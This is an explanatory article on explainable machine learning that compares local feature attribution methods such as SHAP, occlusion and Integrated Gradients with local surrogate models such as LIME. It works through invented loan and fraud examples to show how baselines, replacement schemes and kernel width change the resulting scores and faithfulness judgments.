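# Local feature attribution and local surrogate models: how they differ, and why faithfulness metrics can favour one over the other

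## What is a local explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave the output it did for one particular input, called the explained input. The trained model is a fixed function f that takes an input x, a list of d values, and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will repay. Each position in the list is a feature, such as income or outstanding debt in a loan application, a word in a text, or a patch of pixels in an image.

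People need local explanations because the reasons for most models' predictions are not easy to see. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest of 200 decision trees to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Anyone can inspect each tree, but nobody could read all 200 and work out the reason for one person's score.

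A global explanation summarises how f behaves over all its inputs, while a local explanation applies to one input and may not hold for others. The difference matters to someone whom a bank has refused credit, because income may drive most of the bank's decisions but have had almost no effect on hers. In the United States, the creditor must give her a local explanation, in the form of a notice listing the "principal reasons" for the refusal. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) take the rules to require reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision.

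### Two questions about one prediction

Attribution methods start from the question of how the output would change without a given feature. They produce a local attribution, which is a vector of scores that measure how much each feature contributed to f(x). In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) unified 26 existing methods under the principle of simulating a feature's removal and measuring its influence. SHAP, one of the most widely used, is based on the Shapley value, a feature's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features.

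Surrogate methods start from a different question: "what simple rule imitates the model near here?" Their product is a local surrogate, a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates f on inputs near x. LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a g that stays close to f around x and is still simple enough for a person to take in. (Covert and his co-authors count LIME among their 26 methods too, so the border between the families is not a clean one.)

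A surrogate g makes its own predictions, so anyone can give it a new input and compare the result with f's output. As Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a list of attribution scores does not by itself predict anything.

An invented lender shows how much the two answers can differ. Its model scores applications on yearly income and existing debt, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. Every £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score. The first £5,000 of debt has no effect, each further £1,000 up to £10,000 subtracts 0.06, and any debt above that leaves the penalty at 0.30. An applicant with an income of £28,000 and debts of £15,000 scores 0.30, so the lender refuses her.

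Finding out what the refused applicant's debt contributed means running the model without it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so in practice removing a feature means replacing its value with one that represents its absence. The replacement values come from a reference input called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data, or a purpose-made input such as a blurred copy of an image. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £5,000, who scores 0.62. Replacing the refused applicant's debt with the baseline debt raises her score from 0.30 to 0.60, so her debt contributed −0.30. Replacing her income instead raises it from 0.30 to 0.32, so her income contributed −0.02. The two contributions add up to −0.32, which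 is exactly her prediction minus the baseline prediction. This property is called completeness.

The surrogate g is fitted over a neighbourhood, which is a distribution of altered inputs. Suppose the neighbourhood covers incomes from £26,000 to £30,000 and debts from £13,000 to £17,000. Within those limits f is linear, so a linear g can match it exactly. The coefficient on income is 0.01 per £1,000, and the coefficient on debt is zero because small changes in debt at this level don't affect f.

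| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Attribution score | Surrogate coefficient, per £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £28,000 | £30,000 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Debt | £15,000 | £5,000 | −0.30 | 0 |

Debt is almost the only feature that matters in one column and does not matter at all in the other. Both columns are correct, because they are answers to different questions. The applicant was refused the loan because of her debt, but paying off £1,000 of it would not raise her score.

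Both answers also depend on a choice that the model does not determine. If the lender had used a baseline applicant with debts of £12,000, the attribution score for debt would have been zero, because that applicant already receives the full penalty. If the neighbourhood had included debts below £10,000, the fitted line would have given debt a negative coefficient. Sarpong and Commey make the general point for attributions: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

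When several features are removed at once, a mask records which features keep their values and which ones the baseline replaces. It is a string with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each feature replaced. For the applicant, with income written first, the mask 11 gives her own score of 0.30, 10 gives 0.60, 01 gives 0.32 and 00 gives the baseline's 0.62. There are 2^d possible masks for d features, which means four for two features and 128 for seven. Surrogate methods also use masks. In LIME's formal definition, g takes a string of zeros and ones for the presence or absence of each component.

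Altering an input can produce one that makes no sense. Patel warns that if a table has a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, altering the columns independently can produce a person with two occupations or none. Such a row is an off-distribution input, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on it may mean little.

The split between the two columns of the loan table also appears in real software. Patel ran LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, on the same 120 people from the census data. The SHAP values were in units of probability and added up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. With LIME's default grouping of numbers into bins switched off, each LIME coefficient for a numeric feature was a slope, meaning the change in the surrogate's output per standard deviation of that feature in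 the training data. A score of 0.05 therefore means something different in each tool. Patel compared magnitudes only after dividing each score by the total size of all the scores in its explanation, which puts the numbers on one scale but still leaves LIME's as slopes and SHAP's as contributions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that many researchers confused the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no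 reason to doubt it.

Better user performance is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's output. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the outputs that come with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

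Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour for a particular input. The second wording fits LIME and KernelSHAP better, because both methods feed altered inputs to f and record its outputs without examining its internal workings.

Explanations are hard to check because there are usually no ground-truth attributions to compare them with. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, gives this as the reason why, in most cases, no metric shows unambiguously how good a method is in absolute terms. People cannot supply the ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Annotators can mark the features that ought to matter, but the model may have reached its output another way, and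 a wrong output needs explaining as much as a right one. The annotators' marks record what people find reasonable, which is plausibility, not faithfulness. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) also names the lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to comparing faithfulness metrics with each other.

Very simple models are an exception. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) included logistic regressions in its experiments. A logistic regression adds up its weighted features before turning the sum into a probability, so the team could write the true contribution of feature i to that sum as x_i c_i, the feature's value times its learned coefficient. But this answers only one of the two questions, namely how much the sum changes when the feature is removed by setting it to a baseline of zero. A linear surrogate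 of the same sum would return c_i alone, which is also faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic who looks for an input where the two disagree will find one. Local methods suit this approach because their explanations are meant to describe the model only near x.

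### The disagreement problem

When no correct explanation is known, a natural check is to run several methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree about the top features, their order or their signs. One had seen a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other. Hardly anyone minded that the raw numbers differed. Of the 25, 24 said that values from different methods cannot be compared directly, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

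The team then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input value changes. On COMPAS, which describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, they computed the rank correlation between each pair of explanations, which is 1 when the two order the features identically and −1 when the orders are reversed. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, the team compared the top 11 words in each ranking. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both.

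Sampling noise cannot account for all of this. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, but on COMPAS the team ran KernelSHAP over all 128 masks, which gives exact Shapley values, and for the other sampling methods it raised the sample size until the explanations stopped changing much. The count of 10 pairs in 15 does not measure the distance between surrogates and Shapley attributions, because only one pair compares LIME with KernelSHAP and the others all involve a gradient method. On photographs, with whole segments of the image as features, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement may depend a good deal on how finely the image is divided.

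Finally, the team showed 25 people, roughly half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. For each pair of methods, according to the paper's appendix, the team had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed best. Even so, 68% of the answers were that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. People who chose one explanation often gave reasons that did not refer to the model. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third (32%) concerned which explanation matched intuition better, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant would not choose because "the two methods have different interpretations", so the choice depended, as it does for the loan applicant, on whether one wanted a comparison with some baseline or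 the immediate local behaviour.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. The paper reports these two groups together as 86%, though fourteen people is a small base for a percentage. Only two people mentioned measuring faithfulness.

Krishna and colleagues concluded that practitioners need principled metrics to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. There is no known correct explanation to compare against, so a faithfulness metric tests the explanation by experimenting on f. With a removal metric, the evaluator removes or keeps the features that the explanation ranks highest and records the change in output. With an approximation metric, the evaluator uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs on altered inputs and records the error. The usual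 approximation metric for surrogates is local fidelity, which measures how closely g agrees with f over a neighbourhood of x.

Faithfulness metrics also disagree, because their designers must decide which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues show that three established metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Barr and colleagues found little consensus among three metrics on tabular data, and for one metric the top-ranked explanation changed with the number of features they perturbed.

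## How do attribution methods score a feature by removing it?

The loan applicant's attribution scores came from occlusion, the simplest removal method, which replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. It takes only one extra run of the model per feature. The applicant's scores satisfied completeness only because the lender's model adds the effect of income to the effect of debt. In most models, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, which can make occlusion scores misleading.

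Suppose a bank's model scores card payments for fraud using two features, the payment's country and its currency. The input to be explained is a payment abroad in a foreign currency, and the baseline is a domestic payment in pounds.

| Features kept from the explained payment | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Country only | 0.70 |
| Currency only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Removing the country lowers the fraud score from 0.80 to 0.50, so occlusion gives the country 0.30. Removing the currency lowers it to 0.70, so the currency gets 0.10. These add up to 0.40, but the payment's fraud score is 0.70 above the baseline. They fall short because the features are partly redundant, so when the bank removes one, the other still keeps the fraud score high. If either feature alone had been enough to reach 0.80, both would have got zero, and the high fraud score would have had no apparent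 cause. Covert and his co-authors warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a group of correlated features that together matter a great deal.

Interactions can cause the opposite error. If the fraud score rose from 0.10 to 0.80 only when both country and currency were foreign, removing either feature would return the score to 0.10. Each feature would get an attribution of 0.70, so the attributions would add up to twice the actual rise.

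### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with both problems by measuring a feature's effect for every subset of the other features, not only when all of them are present. It starts from a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their values. The table above lists v(S) for the fraud example. With all features present, v equals f(x), and with none present it equals the baseline prediction.

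We start from the baseline payment and put the features back one at a time. If the country comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, an effect of 0.60, and the currency then adds 0.10. If the currency comes first, it adds 0.40 and the country then adds 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives the country (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.45 and the currency (0.10 + 0.40)/2 = 0.25. These add up to 0.70, as they should, because the two features together raise the score from 0.10 to 0.80.

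For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, each of the two possible sets gets a weight of one half, as in the calculation above.

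The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it. Its main attraction is a uniqueness result. Only the Shapley value satisfies completeness (which game theorists call efficiency) together with these conditions:

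- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

Occlusion satisfies these three as well, so what the Shapley value adds is completeness.

The exact formula requires computing v for all 2^d sets, which is over a million for 20 features, so software usually works from a sample. KernelSHAP, for instance, estimates the scores by fitting a weighted regression to the outputs for a sample of masks.

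### The choices inside a removal method

Occlusion and the Shapley value can start from the same v and differ only in how they turn it into scores. *Explaining by Removing* generalises this by describing each removal method by how it removes features, which output it measures as it does so, and how it summarises the effects. The options for these three choices can be combined freely, and Covert and his co-authors built and compared more than 60 new methods this way.

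| Method | What replaces a removed feature | Output watched | How the effects become scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other rows of the data | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Values that fit the features kept | Error of the prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey pixels | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |
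| LIME for tables | Random values different from the original | Prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |

The choice of output to explain can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose the payment in the fraud example was legitimate. The foreign country raised the fraud score, so its attribution for the prediction is positive. But the higher score made the prediction less accurate, so LossSHAP, which measures how much a feature improves the prediction, would give the country a negative attribution.

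LIME is in the table because it also runs the model with groups of features removed. Its image version greys out different sets of segments in a picture and records the model's output for each set. It then fits an additive model to those outputs and uses the coefficients as scores. In this scheme, LIME differs from SHAP mainly in the last column, so calling LIME a surrogate method and SHAP a removal method describes different parts of the same procedure.

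The idea of removal describes LIME less well on tabular data. By default, LIME sorts numbers into bins and "removes" a value by drawing a replacement from a different bin. Because the replacement must avoid the original value's bin, it still depends on that value, so Covert and his co-authors argue that this version does not fully remove the feature. When the user switches binning off, as Patel did, the idea of removal no longer applies.

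### What replaces a removed feature

Shapley scores depend on v, and v depends on the values that stand in for the missing features. There are three common choices.

**Fixed-baseline replacement** takes all the missing values from one reference input. If x_S holds the features kept and x′ is the baseline, v(S) is the output of f on x_S with the missing values filled in from x′. This method is simple, but a convenient baseline can give odd results. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this with a linear model that includes height and weight. An all-zeros baseline compares the person with someone of no height and no weight. An average baseline gives both features a score of zero if the person is of average height and weight, however heavily the model relies on them.

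**Marginal replacement**, which many papers call interventional, uses many rows of the data instead of a single reference. It fills in the missing features from each row, regardless of the values of the kept features, and averages the model's outputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the scores equal the average of the fixed-baseline scores over those rows. In a linear model, using the average row as a single baseline gives the same scores.

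**Conditional replacement**, also called observational replacement, fills in the missing features only with values that are likely given the features kept. Its value function is the expected output of f among inputs that share the values in x_S. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent.

A small invented dataset shows how they differ. Of its 100 people, 50 own their homes and 50 rent. Forty of the owners are over 40 years old, but only ten of the renters are. A model ignores age and gives every owner a credit score of 0.80 and every renter 0.40. The input to be explained is a homeowner over 40.

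| Features kept | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Home ownership only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Age only | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The columns differ only in the row for age. Marginal replacement draws home ownership from all 100 people, half of whom are owners, so the average output is 0.60. Conditional replacement draws it from the 50 people over 40, of whom 40 are owners, so the average is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72.

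With marginal replacement, home ownership scores 0.20 and age scores zero. With conditional replacement, ownership scores (0.20 + 0.08)/2 = 0.14 and age scores (0.12 + 0)/2 = 0.06. Both pairs satisfy completeness, since they add up to 0.20, the difference between this person's score and the average. Both also satisfy the dummy property, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes v. Under conditional replacement, age changes v even though it never changes f, so it can have a nonzero score. We therefore can't use either property to decide which pair is right.

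The argument for marginal replacement is that it is "true to the model", meaning that a feature the model ignores gets no credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend it on causal grounds, treating the removal of a feature as an intervention on the model's input. Changing the age in the form does not turn an owner into a renter, so the other inputs should not depend on the new age. The theory behind SHAP used conditional expectations, while the software used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing et al. argue that the marginal expectations were correct and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" the approximation by making it more conditional.

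Supporters of conditional replacement argue that it is "true to the data". If the lender knows only that someone is over 40, the best estimate of her credit score is 0.72, and the marginal figure of 0.60 does not reflect what her age reveals about home ownership. Covert and his co-authors prove that, for a given data distribution, conditional averaging is the only way to extend a model to incomplete inputs without breaking the laws of probability. Marginal replacement can also create off-distribution inputs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at the same employer. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that fixed-baseline and marginal methods give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistical structure of the data.

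However, conditional replacement is much harder to carry out, because the analyst must estimate a conditional distribution for every set of features, which takes a lot of data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) reports that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. This seems correct for the homeowner. Someone checking whether the model uses age directly needs the score of zero, while someone asking what age reveals about the model's output needs the 0.06. The literature has no settled default either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but Covert and his co-authors give marginal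 replacement as the default in the SHAP software. Two papers that report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five risk datasets to measure how much the choice matters. They trained a fast approximation of each version so that software differences would not distort the comparison. Marginal replacement agreed closely with a variant that draws each missing feature separately. Conditional replacement spread the scores over more features and was harder to approximate. Its fast version found the same top feature as a slower, more accurate calculation about 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal replacement, though both figures varied widely.

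The team also showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation. But conditional replacement raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by more than 50%, which is a reason to be careful with it when people will act on the scores.

### Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes

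Integrated Gradients reaches a complete set of scores without removing features one by one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced it for neural networks, where software can compute the gradient cheaply. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained input x, changing all the features together, and adds up each feature's slope along the way. The score of feature i is

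IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained input. The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the line. Multiplying it by the distance that the feature has moved turns a slope into a contribution.

For the refused loan applicant, the line runs from the baseline debt of £5,000 to her own £15,000, which is ten steps of £1,000. The slope is −0.06 per £1,000 over the first five steps and zero over the last five, where the penalty has reached its limit. The average slope is −0.03, and multiplying by ten gives debt a score of −0.30. Her income is £2,000 below the baseline and its slope is 0.01 per £1,000 throughout, so income scores −0.02. Occlusion gave the same scores.

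Completeness holds for Integrated Gradients in general, because adding up a smooth function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A score of −0.30 means that the feature contributes −0.30, in the units of the model's output, to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Completeness also means that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature receives the whole difference in output.

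Completeness does not determine how features that act together should share the credit. For example, suppose f = x₁ × x₂², with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. The output is 1 only because both features are present, and the Shapley value gives each of them one half. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ one third and x₂ two thirds, because the output responds more steeply to x₂ along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Both methods satisfy completeness here, since their scores sum to 1, the difference between the output and the baseline output.

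The baseline matters here as much as it does for Shapley values. For images, a common choice is a completely black picture. Any black pixel then scores zero, since x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the model relies on that pixel to recognise the object. The method also needs a model with useful gradients, which rules out ordinary random forests because their output changes only in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

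### Attributions that remove nothing

Researchers also call the raw gradient at x an attribution, though it uses no baseline and removes no feature. For the refused applicant, the gradient is 0.01 per £1,000 for income and zero for debt. These values match the surrogate's coefficients in the loan example, not the removal-based attribution scores.

SmoothGrad, another widely used method, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. On the loan model, it would still give debt a score of zero if all the noisy copies had debts above £10,000. With more noise, some copies would fall into the range where debt matters, and the score would turn negative. The score is therefore an average slope near x that depends on the amount of noise.

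In her lecture slides, Lee (2022), a co-author of both SHAP and *Explaining by Removing*, distinguishes removal methods from gradient methods. Removal methods analyse the effect of taking information away, while gradient methods analyse the model's sensitivity to small changes. The usual vocabulary obscures this distinction because gradients, SmoothGrad and Shapley values all give one number per feature. A reader has to know how a method computed its numbers to tell whether they are contributions or slopes.

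## How is a local surrogate fitted, and how much depends on its neighbourhood?

LIME's scores can be either contributions or slopes, depending on how it alters the input. The original version, which *Why Should I Trust You?* describes for text and images, alters the input with masks. It has six steps:

1. Simplify the features. LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use less readable features, such as numerical codes for words.
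2. Sample masks. Each mask z′ keeps a random selection of the parts and removes the rest.
3. Query the model. LIME turns each mask into a full input z, for instance by greying out the patches marked 0, and records f(z).
4. Weight the samples. A sample at distance D(x, z) from the explained input gets the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. The distance is usually the cosine distance for text and the ordinary straight-line distance for images.
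5. Select features. The user sets a limit K on the length of the explanation, and LIME picks K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero.
6. Fit the surrogate. A weighted least-squares regression on the K chosen parts gives the coefficients, which are the explanation.

Together, the steps give an approximate solution to the problem

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]².

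G is the set of permitted surrogates, here the linear models. The loss L sums the squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the model's, giving nearby samples the most weight. The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly is intractable, so LIME chooses the features first and then fits the coefficients. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction on a laptop in 2016 took under three seconds for a 1,000-tree random forest and about ten minutes for an image network.

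The card payment from the fraud example shows how the kernel width affects the surrogate. Its score is 0.80 with both foreign features, 0.70 with only the country, 0.50 with only the currency and 0.10 with neither. Let D² be the number of features removed, and suppose LIME samples all four masks equally often and keeps both features in the surrogate. Least squares then gives the following results.

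| Kernel width σ | Weight, one feature removed | Weight, both removed | Intercept | Country | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000015 | almost 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Removing the country lowers the model's output by 0.30 if the currency is still foreign and by 0.60 if it is not. The country's coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects, and the kernel width sets the weights. At σ = 1, for example, it is 0.73 × 0.30 + 0.27 × 0.60 = 0.38. The narrowest kernel gives the occlusion scores and the widest gives the Shapley values, though the latter match holds only because there are just two features.

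Published accounts of LIME's default width for tabular data disagree. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) uses the public LIME library on its default settings and gives the width as 0.75√d, where d is the number of features. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives 0.75d, and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.75. With 20 features, the three widths are 3.4, 15 and 0.75.

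Even a kernel width of 0.75√d is not very local. If D² is again the number of features changed, a sample that changes every feature still has 17% of the weight of an unchanged one, whatever the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), gives the kernel in the default implementation as exp(−D²/2σ²), which raises that weight to 41%.

### Masks, bins and noise

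In the image and text versions, a coefficient estimates how much a patch or word contributes to the output, compared with leaving it out. The theory supports this reading. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models the coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derived a formula for the coefficients when the number of samples is large, and found that the explanations make sense for linear models and simple decision trees.

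By default, tabular LIME instead divides each numeric feature into four bins with equal shares of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value fell in the same bin as the original, so an explanation reads "debt between £9,000 and £20,000 lowers the score". Since a value lands in the original bin only one time in four, the average sample moves three quarters of the features to a different bin.

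Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, even if one is near the edge of a bin. Crossing that edge can change the explanation completely.

With binning switched off, LIME's coefficients are slopes, as in Patel's census test. LIME draws the altered values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the data, and Laugel and colleagues point out that this distribution does not depend on x. Gaudel and colleagues propose a variant of LIME that adds noise to the values of x instead, so its samples can stay near x. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) note in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that people commonly read LIME coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, which are slopes. That reading suits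 tabular data without bins. A binned coefficient compares being in a range with being outside it, and a coefficient for an image patch compares the patch with a grey one.

### What the fitted model adds

At σ = 1, the surrogate for the card payment is

g = 0.26 + 0.38 × country + 0.18 × currency,

where each feature is 1 if it keeps its foreign value and 0 otherwise. For a payment with a foreign country and a domestic currency, g predicts 0.64, and the model's own output is 0.70. Over the four masks, the surrogate has a weighted R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A bare list of attribution scores comes with neither an intercept nor a measure of fit.

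However, the coefficients do not satisfy completeness, because they add up to 0.56 while the payment's fraud score is 0.70 above the baseline. Even with the intercept included, g gives the explained payment a score of 0.82 instead of 0.80.

*Why Should I Trust You?* suggests showing the user how well the surrogate fits, because a model may be too irregular near x for any linear surrogate to approximate. But the fit is measured only on changes that the masks can make. For example, if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal this, because the remaining patches are still sepia.

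A local surrogate need not be linear, but it still needs a definition of "near". Anchors produces if-then rules, and LORE fits a small decision tree to the neighbours and takes a rule from it. MAPLE does fit a linear model, but first uses a forest of decision trees to choose which training examples count as near.

### When the wider pattern hides the local one

Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME tends to hide features that matter locally behind features that matter across the whole dataset. LIME draws its samples from the full range of the data and relies on the kernel to make the fit local. Nearly all of those samples are affected by the global features, but few may be affected by a local one.

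They demonstrated this with a random forest trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard artificial dataset. The boundary between the two classes winds between the crescents, so its direction varies from place to place. But LIME's linear boundaries for three scattered points had similar slopes, close to that of the straight line that best separates the crescents as a whole.

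Their alternative first finds the nearest point where the model's classification changes, then draws its samples in a small ball around that point. They compared it with default LIME and with a version of LIME that used a narrower kernel, tuned for each dataset. They scored each surrogate on how well it reproduced the model's classes in a small ball around the explained input, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a dataset of credit-card clients, default LIME scored 0.67, the narrower kernel 0.70 and the new method 0.85. On the crescents, the narrower kernel did nearly as well as the new method (0.96 against 0.97), but on tennis statistics it did slightly worse than the default (0.83 against 0.85).

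The test suits the new method because it counts only whether the surrogate puts points on the correct side of the boundary. The new method and LIME also explain the model's behaviour in different places. The refused loan applicant has an income of £28,000 and debts of £15,000, while the nearest approved applicant has an income of about £29,400 and debts of about £6,900. At that lower level of debt, an extra £1,000 owed changes the score six times as much as an extra £1,000 earned. A surrogate centred on the approved applicant would make debt the main feature, while one centred on the refused applicant gives debt a coefficient of zero. The refused applicant would probably find the first surrogate more useful, but it describes the model's behaviour at some distance from her.

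### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

Narrowing the kernel looks like the obvious way to make LIME more local. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that it can go badly wrong even when the model is linear. They analysed binned LIME with a kernel that measures distance on the original values. If the model multiplies feature j by a_j, the formula for the LIME coefficient works out as

β_j = a_j × (average of feature j inside the bin − average of feature j outside it),

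where the kernel weights both averages. The good news is that β_j is proportional to a_j, so a feature that the model ignores gets zero. The bad news is that the bracket depends on the kernel width and can itself be zero.

Suppose a feature's values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input has the value 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to about 0.67. At a kernel width of about 0.88, the weighted averages inside and outside the bin are equal, so the coefficient is zero however heavily the model relies on the feature. At greater widths the coefficient has the same sign as a_j. At smaller widths it has the opposite sign, because most of the nearby samples outside the bin are just above it. If a_j is positive, the resulting negative coefficient correctly compares the bin with its surroundings, but a user would read it as evidence that the feature lowers the output.

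The default implementation instead measures distance by counting changed bins. Garreau and von Luxburg found that coefficients can cancel out at certain widths with this distance too. They also found misleading artefacts when the model is a decision tree, whose splits may not line up with LIME's bins.

Small widths can also make every coefficient zero, even without bins. Gaudel and colleagues found this at σ = 0.1 for a random forest trained on wine data. Nearly all the weight fell on the explained input, and a regression on effectively one point can return only a constant. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

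LIME's software normally uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the loss based on the sum of the squared coefficients. In the fraud example, suppose LIME draws each of the four masks 250 times and the penalty has a weight of 1. At σ = 1, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%. At σ = 0.3, the 500 samples without the foreign country have a combined weight of 0.004, which is far too small to offset the penalty, so the country's coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.001.

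*GLIME* (2023) identifies tiny sample weights as one cause of LIME's instability, because they let the regularization penalty dominate the fit unless the number of samples is enormous. One of its theorems gives a number of samples that guarantees accurate coefficients and grows in proportion to e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that number by about 160,000. LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, but the theorem shows why a narrower kernel requires many more of them.

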